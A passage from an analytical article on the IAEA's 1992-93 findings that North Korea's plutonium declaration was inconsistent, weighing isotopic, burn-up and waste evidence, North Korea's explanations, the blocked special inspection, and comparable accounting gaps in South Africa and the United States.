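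This explanation works only if the less irradiated rods happened to go in first, when losses were highest. Inspectors could have tested it against records of each load, but North Korea supplied few. The explanation also has to account for the plutonium left in the glove boxes. Albright reports that its composition differed from the product's too, although the glove boxes handled only plutonium that was about to become product. Dust from one load might differ a little from the final blend, but Rich Hooper, another former IAEA official in the PNNL oral history, recalls that the plutonium in this area resembled nothing that North Korea had declared. He took this as a sign that there was more plutonium somewhere.

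### A burn-up higher than declared

North Korea had also described how the reactor had irradiated the damaged rods. Inspectors can turn such a history into an expected burn-up:

burn-up = P × D × r / M

Here P is the reactor's full heat output in megawatts, D is the number of full-power days the rod spent in the reactor, and M is the mass of fuel in the core in tonnes. The factor r corrects for the rod's position. It is 1 for an average rod, higher near the centre and lower near the edge. With 25 megawatts and 50 tonnes of fuel, an average rod reaches 300 MWd/t after 600 full-power days, and a rod with an r of 1.5 reaches it after 400.

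The IAEA could compare the result with the burn-up it inferred from the plutonium's isotopic composition. According to Albright, the agency calculated a higher burn-up than North Korea had claimed. He puts the burn-up implied by the samples at roughly 300 to 330 MWd/t but does not give North Korea's figure.

The IAEA was troubled because the measured burn-up did not agree with North Korea's own account of the rods. A burn-up in that range was not suspicious in itself. De Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt, drawing on the ISIS book, use 185 MWd/t as the average for the whole core in 1989, in a scenario where North Korea unloaded all of it that year. Rods from the hottest part of the core would have been well above that average, and they may also have been the most likely to fail.

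Albright infers that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it declared. How much more depends on where the plutonium came from. If it came from the declared rods, those rods must have contained more plutonium than their declared history implied. Each megawatt-day yields about 0.9 grams, so 450 kilograms of fuel would contain about 100 grams of plutonium at a burn-up of 250 MWd/t and about 130 grams at 320 MWd/t. A correction of this kind adds tens of grams. But if the plutonium came from other rods, the burn-up indicates only the amount per tonne of fuel, and the total depends on how many rods North Korea reprocessed.

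The calculation is also less direct than the comparison of product and waste, because it depends on the reactor's power history and the value of r for each rod. North Korea disputed how the IAEA handled the variation between rods.

The IAEA's April 1993 report listed two inconsistencies. First, it said the characteristics of the product "are not consistent with the irradiation history of the fuel declared" for the single campaign. Second, it described the product, the waste and the irradiation history as "mutually inconsistent and inconsistent with the declaration that they resulted from the single campaign".

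The two points overlap, but the first alone could mean that North Korea had made a mistake about how long the rods were in the reactor. Correcting that mistake would not have resolved the second, because one batch of fuel has one average composition, and the product and the waste had different ones. Blix had already sent North Korea a list of the principal inconsistencies on 9 February 1993 and asked for historical records and access to two sites that the IAEA suspected of holding nuclear waste. A later IAEA fact sheet puts the mismatch between product and waste at the centre of the dispute.

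### How much of the waste came from other fuel?

If the waste contained plutonium from two sources, its plutonium-240 share would be an average of the two, weighted by how much plutonium each had supplied. The calculation below is illustrative and assumes that the declared fuel had the same composition as the product, 2.4 per cent. Let u be the percentage of plutonium-240 in plutonium from the undeclared fuel, and f the fraction of the plutonium in the waste that came from that fuel. Then

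2.25 = f × u + (1 − f) × 2.4

which gives

f = 0.15 / (2.4 − u)

If u, the plutonium-240 share in the undeclared fuel, was 2.0 per cent, then f is 0.15 divided by 0.4, or about 38 per cent. But nobody outside North Korea knew u, and f changes greatly with it.

The amount of plutonium that North Korea could have separated from the undeclared fuel is more uncertain still, because it also depends on how much the plant lost. Suppose that all 40 grams of North Korea's declared losses went into the sampled waste. At a u of 2.0 per cent, the undeclared fuel would have added 24 grams to them. If those 24 grams were 10 per cent of the plutonium in that fuel, the operators would have recovered the other 90 per cent, or about 216 grams. If they were only 1 per cent of it, the operators would have recovered about 2.4 kilograms. The same steps for other values of u give:

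| Plutonium-240 in undeclared fuel | Approximate burn-up (MWd/t) | Its share of plutonium in the waste | Undeclared product at 10% loss | Undeclared product at 1% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | 290 | 75% | 1.1 kg | 11.9 kg |
| 2.0% | 270 | 38% | 0.22 kg | 2.4 kg |
| 1.8% | 240 | 25% | 0.12 kg | 1.3 kg |
| 1.5% | 200 | 17% | 0.07 kg | 0.8 kg |
| 1.0% | 130 | 11% | 0.04 kg | 0.5 kg |

Every row fits the same two measurements, but the undeclared product ranges from about 40 grams to almost 12 kilograms. The more closely the undeclared fuel resembled the declared fuel, the more of it the waste would have to contain to explain the mismatch, so a small mismatch can go with a large amount of hidden plutonium. If the two fuels had exactly the same composition, there would be no mismatch, however much undeclared fuel North Korea had reprocessed.

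Rounding adds to the uncertainty. If 2.4 was rounded from a value between 2.35 and 2.45, and 2.25 from a value between 2.225 and 2.275, the undeclared share at a u of 2.0 per cent could be anywhere from 21 to 50 per cent. The calculation also covers only the waste that inspectors sampled, so it would miss any waste from another campaign that the operators had sent to a different tank.

The mixing could instead have happened in the product. Suppose the declared fuel had 2.25 per cent plutonium-240, like the waste, and operators had added plutonium with 3 per cent to the product. The added plutonium would then make up a fifth of the product, or about 18 of the declared 90 grams. This would also help explain why the IAEA calculated a higher burn-up than North Korea had declared. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether the product, the waste or both were mixtures.

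Göttsche similarly writes that the IAEA measured too few isotopes for anyone to fully describe two batches of waste in one tank. A full description requires five numbers: the burn-up and age of each batch, and the proportion in which they are mixed.

An analyst can use plutonium-241 to detect a mixture only if the age of each batch is known to within a few months. At low burn-up, the share of plutonium-241 grows with the square of the burn-up, while the share of plutonium-240 grows in proportion to it, so a mixture contains slightly more plutonium-241 than a single fuel with the same plutonium-240 share. For a mixture of 2.0 and 2.4 per cent fuel, the excess is less than 1 per cent, whereas radioactive decay removes about 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 every year. More recent work also uses other elements in the waste. In the computer study *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level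 waste*, Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024) reconstructed the burn-up and age of two batches from the isotope ratios in one mixed sample.

According to Albright, the IAEA's inspectors considered two possible sources for the additional plutonium. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the IRT research reactor than it had declared, which would have yielded a few tens of grams at most. Or it might have removed more rods from the 5 MWe reactor, which could have yielded several kilograms. Fischer writes that only further, more probing investigations could establish which order of magnitude was right. Göttsche's article reports that the IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated undeclared plutonium "in kilogram quantities". The mixing calculation supports the IAEA's own, more cautious wording, "grams or kilograms".

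### Why three discrepancies were harder to explain than one

By early 1993 North Korea had to explain the americium dates, the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste, and the burn-up. Each had possible innocent explanations, but one that explained a single finding often did not account for the others.

Cleaning solvents or poor purification could distort the americium dates, which depend on chemistry as well as radioactive decay, but could not cause the mismatch in plutonium isotopes. Unequal losses from different loads, or older waste in the same tank, could distort the comparison of product and waste, but neither would make plutonium in a glove box look a year too old. The burn-up calculation depends on how neutrons change fuel inside a reactor, so an error in a rod's position or in the reactor's power history could make it wrong, but would not give the product and the waste different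 compositions.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each of the three discrepancies had a one in five chance of arising even if North Korea's declaration was true. If they were fully independent, the chance of all three arising together would be one in 125.

The three discrepancies were not fully independent, however. The burn-up calculation and the comparison with the waste both use the isotopic composition of the product, so a single faulty measurement could have affected both. If those two count as one piece of evidence, the chance rises to one in 25. Uneven irradiation of the rods could also have contributed to both by complicating the burn-up calculation and giving each load of fuel a different composition. North Korea's strongest defence would therefore have explained the two isotopic discrepancies together, but it would still have needed a separate explanation for the americium.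 Undeclared reprocessing of other fuel in 1989 and 1991 could account for all three.

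## Could North Korea's explanations account for the findings?

North Korea gave technical explanations for two of the three discrepancies. It said old waste from a laboratory experiment had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had miscalculated the burn-up of the damaged rods. It also disputed the glove-box results, but did not explain them in its main public statements.

### North Korea's case

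North Korea's General Department of Atomic Energy gave the fullest version of the country's explanations in a January 1995 statement. Pak Gil Yon, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated the statement to the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty before their conference that spring (Pak 1995, *Letter dated 21 March 1995 from the Permanent Representative*).

The department called the discrepancies "a deliberate fabrication by the IAEA secretariat", but it also offered two explanations for them. It said the IAEA had miscalculated the composition and quantity of the plutonium by using average values instead of the burn-up of the damaged rods themselves. It also said the plutonium and the waste differed because North Korean scientists had poured the solution from a plutonium experiment into the waste tank in 1975.

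Choi Hak Gun, the minister of atomic energy, had gone further in March 1993. In a letter that the IAEA reprinted in its April report, he told Blix that the inconsistencies "do not exist". This is hard to reconcile with the 1995 statement. If the 1975 solution changed the composition of the waste, then the IAEA had measured a real difference between the product and the waste, and North Korea was in effect disputing its cause.

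North Korea also said that IAEA staff had admitted they might be wrong. According to the 1995 statement, inspectors who were there in February 1993 said the inconsistencies "might have come from the Agency's calculation error" and agreed to recalculate before further talks. They arrived back in Vienna on 8 February. The next day, Blix asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond the agency's routine access. The IAEA's report does not mention any such admission. Inspectors can offer to check a calculation without believing it is wrong, and a new burn-up calculation would not have changed the other findings. North Korea's complaint about the timing is more reasonable, since one day was too short for a recalculation. But the IAEA had explained its concerns to Choi in detail at a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, and had expected North Korea to provide the missing information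 in January.

The table shows which findings each explanation could account for.

| Finding | Old waste from 1975 | Burn-up miscalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Product and waste differ in composition | Possibly | No |
| Burn-up is higher than declared | No | Possibly |
| Glove-box dust dates from 1989, 1990 and 1991 | The 1989 date at most | No |
| Glove-box plutonium and product differ in composition | No | No |

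### The 1975 experiment

According to Albright, North Korean officials told the IAEA about the experiment during Blix's visit in May 1992, two months before the discrepancies emerged, so they did not invent it to explain the mismatch. They said it had taken place at the Isotope Production Laboratory, a Soviet-built facility next to the research reactor. North Korea says it also told Blix about the solution in the waste tank on that visit, but Albright's account of the visit mentions only the separation.

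The waste contained less plutonium-240 than the product, 2.25 per cent against 2.4 per cent. The 1975 plutonium could therefore explain the mismatch only if its own plutonium-240 share was below 2.25 per cent. Suppose the declared campaign left w grams of plutonium in the waste, with the same composition as the product. If the 1975 plutonium had a plutonium-240 share of u per cent, the amount needed to bring the average down to 2.25 per cent is

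x = 0.15 × w / (2.25 − u)

North Korea's declared losses were about 40 grams, but some of that stayed in the equipment, so the table also shows the result for 10 grams.

| Plutonium-240 in the 1975 plutonium | Needed if the waste held 40 g | Needed if the waste held 10 g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.4 g | 0.9 g |
| 1.0% | 4.8 g | 1.2 g |
| 1.5% | 8 g | 2 g |
| 2.0% | 24 g | 6 g |

A few grams could have been enough, so the explanation is not absurd. But it only works if the fuel had spent a short time in the reactor, and probably only if much of the plutonium from the experiment ended up in the tank. Operators of research reactors usually leave their expensive enriched fuel in for much longer, and its plutonium then contains well over 2.25 per cent plutonium-240. Adding such plutonium to the waste would have reduced the mismatch or reversed it. The 1995 statement gives neither the composition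 of the 1975 plutonium nor the amount that went into the tank.

The Radiochemical Laboratory did not exist in 1975, so North Korea's account also requires that workers either moved the old solution into the laboratory's tanks later or put the 1990 waste into an older tank. Either is possible, and a record of the transfer would have been good evidence for the account.

Inspectors could also have looked for enriched uranium in the waste. According to Braun and colleagues, the IRT originally ran on uranium enriched to 10 per cent uranium-235, and North Korea switched to 80 per cent fuel in 1974. The 5 MWe reactor used natural uranium, which is 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Reprocessing leaves traces of uranium in the waste, so a tank containing IRT waste should have had a higher proportion of uranium-235 than one containing only waste from the damaged rods.

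In a talk in 2000, Albright said that the plutonium in one waste tank did not match the plutonium in another. Contamination in a single tank would explain this mismatch if the plutonium in the other tanks matched the product. Albright did not say whether the other tanks matched.

Even if North Korea was right about the tank, the 1975 solution could not explain the other findings. The IAEA also found that the product did not match the fuel's declared history, and old waste in a tank would not have changed the product.

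### The burn-up of the damaged rods

North Korea's second explanation is more plausible, because the burn-up of individual rods can differ greatly from the core average. The burn-up implied by the product was about 1.7 times the core average that de Troullioud de Lanversin and Kütt use for 1989, and rods near the centre of a core can reach that level.

The reactor's early problems make this more likely. According to Braun and colleagues, operators tried to even out the flow of neutrons in the 1980s by partly inserting the control rods, and later by replacing some fuel rods with steel dummies. These changes would have altered the burn-up of nearby rods. Operators could also replace damaged rods while the reactor was running, so those rods may have come out at different times with different burn-ups.

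It is less clear that the IAEA made the mistake North Korea described. The agency said it had compared the product with the declared history of the fuel that North Korea claimed to have reprocessed. Albright also writes that the IAEA calculated a higher burn-up than North Korea had claimed. If North Korea's claim was about the damaged rods, not the whole core, averaging does not explain the difference.

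A higher burn-up would also mean more plutonium. Lewis's figures for the declaration, 86 rods containing about 90 grams of plutonium, imply a burn-up of about 190 MWd/t, close to the core average. At 320 MWd/t, the same rods would have contained about 150 grams. Accounts of the declaration differ too much for this result to be firm, but it suggests that North Korea's explanation, if true, would have left its declaration short by tens of grams.

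The averaging error could not have caused the mismatch between the product and the waste. Unequal losses from different loads of fuel might have caused it, but North Korea did not make this argument in its 1995 statement.

### The glove boxes

The 1995 statement does not mention the glove boxes. The same department had discussed them a year earlier in a memorandum included in *Letter dated 24 March 1994 from the Permanent Representative* (Pak, 1994), which was sent to the UN Security Council. In March 1994 inspectors had asked to take new swipes from them because a surveillance camera had run out of tape and some seals had broken. North Korea replied that the inspectors had already taken dozens of swipes, and that the two sides disagreed about the measurements and what they meant. It would allow more only after the earlier results had been clarified.

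North Korea offered samples of a tracer liquid that inspectors had earlier put into three of the plant's tanks. The samples could help show whether the plant had run since the last inspection, but not when it had run before 1992. North Korea argued this was enough, since both sides had agreed the visit would not address the completeness of the initial report. New swipes could still have shown whether the IAEA's earlier results were repeatable. The memorandum refers to a difference in measured values but gives no figures, so outsiders could not judge which side was right.

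Neither of North Korea's explanations accounts for the americium dates. The burn-up calculation does not affect them, and the 1975 solution was in a waste tank, while the glove boxes handled purified plutonium at the other end of the process.

North Korea might have argued that workers had taken some of the 1975 plutonium into the glove boxes, perhaps to test the equipment. If both batches had the same share of plutonium-241 when they were separated, a mixture of about 9 per cent plutonium from 1975 and 91 per cent from 1990 would appear to date from 1989. But no amount of plutonium from 1975 could make the mixture appear to date from 1991. The objection about cleaning solvents was stronger, but solvents could not explain the similar results from uncleaned surfaces.

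North Korea would also have had to explain why the plutonium in the glove boxes had a different isotopic composition from the product. Neither old waste in a tank nor a mistake in a burn-up calculation could have caused this difference.

Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought North Korea's account of how the reactor had run, if accepted, could explain a few of the inconsistencies but not all of them. The glove-box measurements were the hardest to explain. Demetrius Perricos, the former inspector, said in the PNNL oral history that "there were no explanations," presumably meaning no satisfactory ones, since North Korea had clearly offered some. The IAEA's report says that North Korea provided some additional information in January 1993, but not satisfactory explanations or adequate documents.

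If North Korea's account was true, documents could have strongly supported it. Reactor logs, for example, could have shown where each damaged rod had been and when it came out. North Korea supplied few records at the time, but by 2008 it had given the United States copies of 18,000 pages from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, according to Braun and colleagues. If those pages included genuine logs from before 1992, North Korea had held the evidence the IAEA was asking for.

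### Which reactor did the extra plutonium come from?

If North Korea's explanations could not account for the findings, it had probably reprocessed material it had not declared. The IAEA's inspectors considered two possible sources. The IRT reactor could have supplied at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium, while the 5 MWe reactor could have supplied several kilograms.

The IRT was a poor source of plutonium because, in fuel enriched to 80 per cent, no more than a fifth of the uranium is uranium-238, the isotope that becomes plutonium. The reactor had also been under IAEA safeguards since 1977, so North Korea would have needed either fuel from before then or a way to remove fuel without inspectors noticing. But operators might well have tested a new reprocessing plant on a small amount of fuel before processing more. In that case, North Korea's declaration would have been false, but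 it would still have had far too little plutonium for a bomb.

To get several kilograms of plutonium, North Korea would have had to remove much of the 5 MWe reactor's first core, which it insisted was still almost entirely in place.

Albright said in 2000 that the IAEA was convinced by early 1993 that there was additional plutonium, but could not tell which reactor had produced it. He also said that the waste in the Radiochemical Laboratory was consistent with North Korea's declaration. He probably meant the quantity of waste, because he had just described how its composition did not match. At the burn-up of the samples, producing each kilogram of plutonium requires about 3.5 tonnes of fuel, and the whole declared campaign involved only roughly half a tonne. If North Korea had separated several kilograms, there should have been much more waste somewhere else. This is why the IAEA wanted to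 inspect two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon.

### What did the IAEA conclude?

The IAEA was more cautious in its April 1993 report than many later accounts have been. It said only that it could not rule out additional plutonium, "grams or kilograms", from either reactor. It concluded that North Korea's information and explanations were not adequate to confirm that the country's initial report was correct and complete.

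On 1 April the IAEA's Board of Governors found North Korea in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Blix had reported non-compliance because North Korea was denying inspectors access to information and sites, so the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. The Board did not base its decision on a finding that North Korea had made more plutonium than it declared.

Later accounts are firmer that there was extra plutonium. An IAEA fact sheet says the analysis "suggested" that undeclared plutonium existed. Fischer, in the agency's official history, writes that the IAEA concluded North Korea had understated how much it had separated, and Albright wrote much the same in 1994. These accounts may well reflect what IAEA staff believed, since a formal report to the Security Council would be more careful. But Fischer and Albright both add that the agency could not tell whether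 the amount was grams or kilograms, and the fact sheet's summary of the findings gives no quantity.

Göttsche's article *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories* goes further, saying that the IAEA had found kilograms of plutonium. This conflicts with the April 1993 report. It also conflicts with the article's own statement that the plutonium could have come from either reactor or both, since Albright's figures suggest that the IRT could not have supplied kilograms. Göttsche based the passage on ISIS's 2000 book, which has separate chapters on the inconsistencies and on how much plutonium North Korea produced. He may have combined the IAEA's findings with outside estimates, which drew on intelligence as well as inspections and did reach kilograms. The IAEA's own report is the better source for what the agency concluded.

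*A Comprehensive History of North Korea's Nuclear Program and Lessons Learned* (Hecker, Carlin and Serbin, 2018) says that the inspections produced "evidence of cheating". Siegfried Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times. "Cheating" implies deliberate deception, which the IAEA did not allege in its 1993 report. The word could apply to hiding a few grams of plutonium as well as several kilograms.

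Hecker seems to have doubted that any early diversion had given North Korea a bomb. In *North Korea Hinge Points*, Hecker and Serbin (2021) estimate that the country had no nuclear weapons at the end of the Clinton administration. For later years, their figures are the number of bombs North Korea had enough material to build. If they counted the same way for 2000, they thought it had less than one bomb's worth of separated plutonium then. But they don't say whether they did, and they describe all their estimates as highly uncertain. North Korea could also have had several kilograms of plutonium without having built a weapon.

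## Why was the discrepancy never resolved?

To settle the dispute, the IAEA needed the operating records from the reactor and the reprocessing plant, and samples of waste that North Korea had not yet shown it. It began asking for more information in the summer of 1992. North Korea supplied some data, refused access to two suspected waste sites, and in March 1993 said it would accept no more inspection teams.

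The IAEA did not take the first discrepancies as proof of cheating. Blix told the UN Security Council in April 1993 that errors in initial reports were common and that closer investigation normally cleared them up (IAEA, 1993). Investigation did resolve some minor inconsistencies in North Korea's report, but the mismatch between the plutonium and the waste remained.

### A building that lost a floor

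After the discrepancies appeared in July 1992, the IAEA asked to see two sites at Yongbyon that it thought might be linked to nuclear waste. North Korea allowed brief visits on 11 and 14 September. IAEA officials found nothing nuclear at the first site and lost interest in it. At the second, about 150 metres east of the Radiochemical Laboratory and behind a small ridge, they saw a one-storey building under military control with some military equipment inside. According to Albright, they had no instruments that could detect a hidden basement.

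That autumn the IAEA received American satellite photographs of Yongbyon. The early pictures showed the building with two storeys, but in later ones only the upper one was visible because someone had piled earth around the lower floor. The pictures also showed two trenches between the building and the Radiochemical Laboratory, which suggested that workers had laid pipes there. The building, now usually called Building 500, was first publicly identified as a waste store in 1993, according to Beyond Parallel, a website on Korean affairs.

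The photographs also showed a site that the officials had not visited, now known as the Old Waste Site. It had a concrete structure with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes for liquid and solid waste. The Soviet Union had helped countries that had its research reactors build stores of this type, and IAEA inspectors knew one at Tuwaitha, outside Baghdad. In later pictures, earth covered the structure, the road to it was gone, and trees and shrubs grew on top. North Korea had shown inspectors a different waste store across the road. Albright describes that store as new and barely used, so the older waste from the IRT research reactor had to be somewhere else.

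Accounts differ on when North Korea hid the two sites. An American official told Albright that it did so shortly before inspections began in May 1992. Blix told the Security Council that the pictures of the Old Waste Site were taken in the autumn and showed the work in progress. If Blix was right, North Korea was burying the site while the IAEA was asking questions about its waste. Soil blocks radiation, so covering a waste store with it can be sensible, but that would not explain why anyone removed the road and planted trees.

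### What the waste could have shown

Blix had compared the declared plutonium and waste to two mismatched gloves. He argued that there should be other plutonium somewhere that matched the waste, and other waste that matched the plutonium. Plutonium is easy to hide because a few kilograms take up no more space than a fist. The waste is much bulkier and needs special storage, so the IAEA had a better chance of finding it.

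Waste from an undeclared campaign would have its own isotopic composition, which inspectors could compare with the product and the dust from the glove boxes. The two sites also corresponded roughly to the two possible sources of extra plutonium. Pipes seemed to run from the Radiochemical Laboratory to Building 500, so that building was the more likely place for waste from a large campaign on fuel from the 5 MWe reactor. The Old Waste Site probably served the IRT, which could have supplied only tens of grams of plutonium. The site might also have held waste from the 1975 experiment, in which case samples could have tested North Korea's explanation for the mismatch.

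Inspectors could also have estimated the quantity of plutonium from the volume of waste. Blix said reprocessing produces about 200 cubic metres of waste per kilogram of plutonium. At that rate, the declared campaign would have left roughly 20 cubic metres, and a campaign that yielded 5 kilograms would have left 1,000.

Volume is only a rough guide, however. A 2005 analysis by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that reprocessing 100 tonnes of North Korean fuel would produce about 500 cubic metres of highly radioactive liquid and 300 of intermediate-level waste (reported in Open Nuclear Network, 2026). At about 3.5 tonnes of fuel per kilogram of plutonium, that comes to only 28 cubic metres of waste per kilogram. Blix may have been counting low-level waste as well. Operators can also boil off much of the water and store the rest in a smaller tank.

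The fission products are a better measure because they stay behind when the water evaporates. Each megawatt-day of heat comes from splitting about 1.05 grams of atoms, and in this type of reactor it also yields about 0.9 grams of plutonium. So, as an approximation,

plutonium in the fuel ≈ 0.9 / 1.05 × fission products ≈ 0.86 × fission products

The declared rods, with about 130 grams of plutonium, would have left about 150 grams of fission products. Fuel containing 5 kilograms of plutonium would have left nearly 6 kilograms of them. In practice, an analyst would measure the concentration of one long-lived fission product, such as caesium-137, multiply it by the volume of waste in the tank and correct for decay.

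This would have given the total only if inspectors had found all the waste. If they had found kilograms of fission products under Building 500, North Korea could hardly have defended its declaration. An empty basement would have helped North Korea but not cleared it, since the operators could have moved the waste or stored it elsewhere.

### From an invitation to a special inspection

At first the IAEA tried to get into the sites informally. In November 1992 Blix offered to send senior officials to North Korea, but North Korea preferred to meet in Vienna. There, Blix asked Choi, the minister of atomic energy, to let officials return to the building and take samples from below ground. According to Blix's briefing, he also asked for access to the buried site at that meeting, but the IAEA's April 1993 report doesn't mention a possible second site until its account of 22 December.

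Blix based the request on North Korea's standing invitation to visit any site. The IAEA had never carried out a special inspection of an undeclared site, and its officials thought an informal visit would be less dramatic and easier for North Korea to accept. The North Koreans said taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal", but did not refuse outright. In the following weeks they objected to any visit, and in January they told a team of senior IAEA officials that both sites were military and unrelated to nuclear work.

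The safeguards agreement gave the IAEA a stronger option, which was to seek a special inspection under Article 73 if a state's information and explanations were not enough for it to do its job. The two sides then had to consult immediately. Inspectors normally needed the state's agreement to enter extra locations, and a state that disagreed could take the dispute to arbitration, which might have lasted months. But if the Board of Governors decided that an action was "essential and urgent" for verifying that no nuclear material had gone to weapons, Article 18 allowed it to call on the state to act without delay, even if arbitration had begun.

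On 9 February 1993, Blix formally requested historical records, information on waste disposal, and access to both sites with permission to take samples. Choi brought a delegation to Vienna on 20 and 21 February. The delegation supplied some useful data on how the 5 MWe reactor had run, but did not resolve the main inconsistencies or offer access to the sites.

The Board met the next day. In a closed session, IAEA experts explained the discrepancies and showed members the satellite pictures. On 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a vote, declaring access to the information and the two sites "essential and urgent". That phrase came from Article 18, and using it removed arbitration as a reason for delay. The Board told Blix to report back within a month.

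Blix proposed that a team arrive in Pyongyang on 16 March. Choi replied on 10 March that North Korea was in a "state of semi-war" because the United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and that it could not consider receiving the team. Two days later, North Korea announced that it was withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix pointed out the same day that the safeguards agreement would remain in force until June, because the treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. On 16 March Choi wrote that North Korea could not receive any inspection teams, which ruled out ordinary inspections as well as the special one.

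The Board confirmed on 18 March that the agreement still applied, and Blix asked for access again. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance. It also found, under Article 19, that the IAEA could not verify that no material had gone to weapons, and reported both findings to the Security Council.

### Military sites and foreign intelligence

North Korea set out its objections most fully in its withdrawal statement, which the IAEA reprinted in its April report. Its main argument was that the sites were military. It said that it could not open its bases to its enemies because the country was divided and under nuclear threat from the United States, and that if it opened one base, the Americans would soon demand another.

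This fear had some basis, because the Korean War had ended without a peace treaty and an inspector's observations from inside a base could be useful to an opponent. But the IAEA told North Korea that it had no interest in non-nuclear military matters and only wanted to know what the space under the building's floor was for. On 19 March Blix offered to discuss arrangements that would limit the security risk, as long as inspectors could still take samples. Choi replied that special inspections "could not be a matter of discussion".

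The IAEA also rejected the idea that calling a site military put it off limits. Otherwise, a state could keep inspectors out of a plant by stationing soldiers there. The agreement let a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine propulsion, but the state had to tell the IAEA and agree on arrangements first. North Korea did not rely on that provision, because it said the sites had no connection with nuclear activity. Inspectors could have tested that claim with a short visit and a few samples.

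North Korea's second complaint was that the United States, its enemy, had fabricated the satellite pictures, and that accepting an inspection based on them would legitimise spying. The IAEA answered that its own samples had cast doubt on the initial report, and that it could not then ignore information about where the missing waste might be. The dates support the IAEA's account, because the discrepancies emerged in July and the pictures arrived in the autumn. Even so, the IAEA's best evidence about the sites came from one government, which had an interest in the result.

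In March 2023, commercial satellites photographed North Korea digging at the Old Waste Site, according to *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023), an article on 38North, a website that analyses North Korea. The IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) reports that the digging exposed liquid waste tanks and compartments for solid waste. The American pictures of the site had therefore been accurate, and North Korea's claim that it was not nuclear was false. The new pictures cannot show what was in the tanks or when it was put there, so they do not prove that North Korea separated extra plutonium.

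North Korea also accused the IAEA of bias, complaining that the agency wanted to inspect North Korean bases but ignored its demand for inspections of American nuclear weapons and bases in South Korea. The IAEA had no power to carry out those inspections, because the treaty does not place the weapons of the recognised nuclear powers under safeguards. Blix called the accusations unfair and said the Board agreed. The Board had adopted its March resolution without a vote, which is some evidence of wide support, although a board of governments is not a neutral judge of its own secretariat.

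### Access after 1993

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. According to Nuclear Monitor's *Accident and metallic plutonium in N.Korea* (1993), North Korea again refused access to the two waste sites in August. Western governments considered it still bound by the treaty. North Korea argued that it had left and had only suspended the effect of leaving while it talked to the United States.

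In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the 5 MWe reactor without the safeguards measures the IAEA had requested. It also refused to let inspectors set aside a few hundred rods from known positions, and those rods could have shown whether the first core had been in the reactor since 1986. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* quoted a report in which Blix warned that the chance to check this would be gone within days. On 2 June the IAEA declared that it had been lost.

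Inspectors returned to Yongbyon and stayed continuously from November 1994 to December 2002, and again from July 2007 to April 2009. But their job was to confirm that certain facilities stayed frozen or shut down, under political agreements between governments. They could watch the Radiochemical Laboratory but were not allowed to investigate how it had been used before 1992. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since April 2009, and The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that the agency still relies on satellite imagery and open sources.

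The evidence at the waste sites may be changing. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) describes a new concrete vault with nine probable hatches, about 100 metres from the Old Waste Site, and suggests that North Korea uncovered the old vaults to regain access to them. Open Nuclear Network lists inspection, retrieval, clean-up and additional storage as possible reasons for the work, and concludes that satellite images cannot show which is correct. If workers have moved the old waste or mixed it with newer waste, future inspectors will have more trouble tracing it to particular campaigns.

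### Missing material in South Africa and the United States

North Korea's refusals made it look guilty, but other countries have had much larger discrepancies without anyone showing they had hidden material. South Africa is the closest comparison, because the IAEA was checking its initial report at about the same time. Göttsche describes the case in *Nuclear archaeology to assess fissile-material inventories for nuclear safety and security*.

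South Africa had enriched uranium, which means increasing its share of uranium-235. An enrichment plant divides the uranium-235 it receives between the enriched product and the depleted leftovers, called tails. Inspectors can therefore calculate how much product there should be:

uranium-235 in product = uranium-235 in feed − uranium-235 in tails

A plant produces far more tails than product, so a small error in the tails' uranium-235 content causes a large error in the expected product. With 500 tonnes of tails, for example, an error of 0.1 percentage points would change the expected product by 500 kilograms of uranium-235.

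South Africa did not know exactly how much uranium-235 its tails contained. It calculated the resulting uncertainty at 526 kilograms, or about 20 bombs' worth by the IAEA's usual figure of 25 kilograms per bomb. South Africa said the difference between the expected and measured stock was less than a fifth of that, but a fifth would still be enough for about four bombs.

South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons, so inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. But it had handed over its operating records, which were consistent with the declared stock, so the remaining doubt was largely about the tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment. Thomas Cochran, an American physicist, suggested measuring them more accurately. Inspectors finally accounted for the uranium after fully measuring the various forms of waste.

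The United States has not resolved the discrepancy in its own plutonium accounts. As of 2009, it had 2.4 tonnes less plutonium than its records indicated. That is about 24,000 times the amount North Korea declared in 1992, and in theory enough for hundreds of weapons. Göttsche writes that it is unclear whether any of the missing plutonium ever existed.

A 2012 report by the US Department of Energy attributes the gap to causes such as poor measurements, plutonium stuck in equipment, accidental spills, and recording and rounding errors. About 68 per cent of the gap dates from before the late 1960s, when instruments and reactor calculations were less accurate. The plutonium in waste was particularly hard to measure. In 1996 the government estimated it at 3.4 tonnes, but later assessments put it at 12.7 tonnes, an increase almost four times the size of the remaining gap.

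A shortage in the accounts is therefore weak evidence of concealment, especially in a large, old nuclear programme. North Korea's discrepancies were more suspicious because spills and rounding errors can make a total wrong, but they do not change plutonium's isotopic composition or the date it was purified. Innocent explanations were still possible, and the IAEA needed records and further samples to test them.

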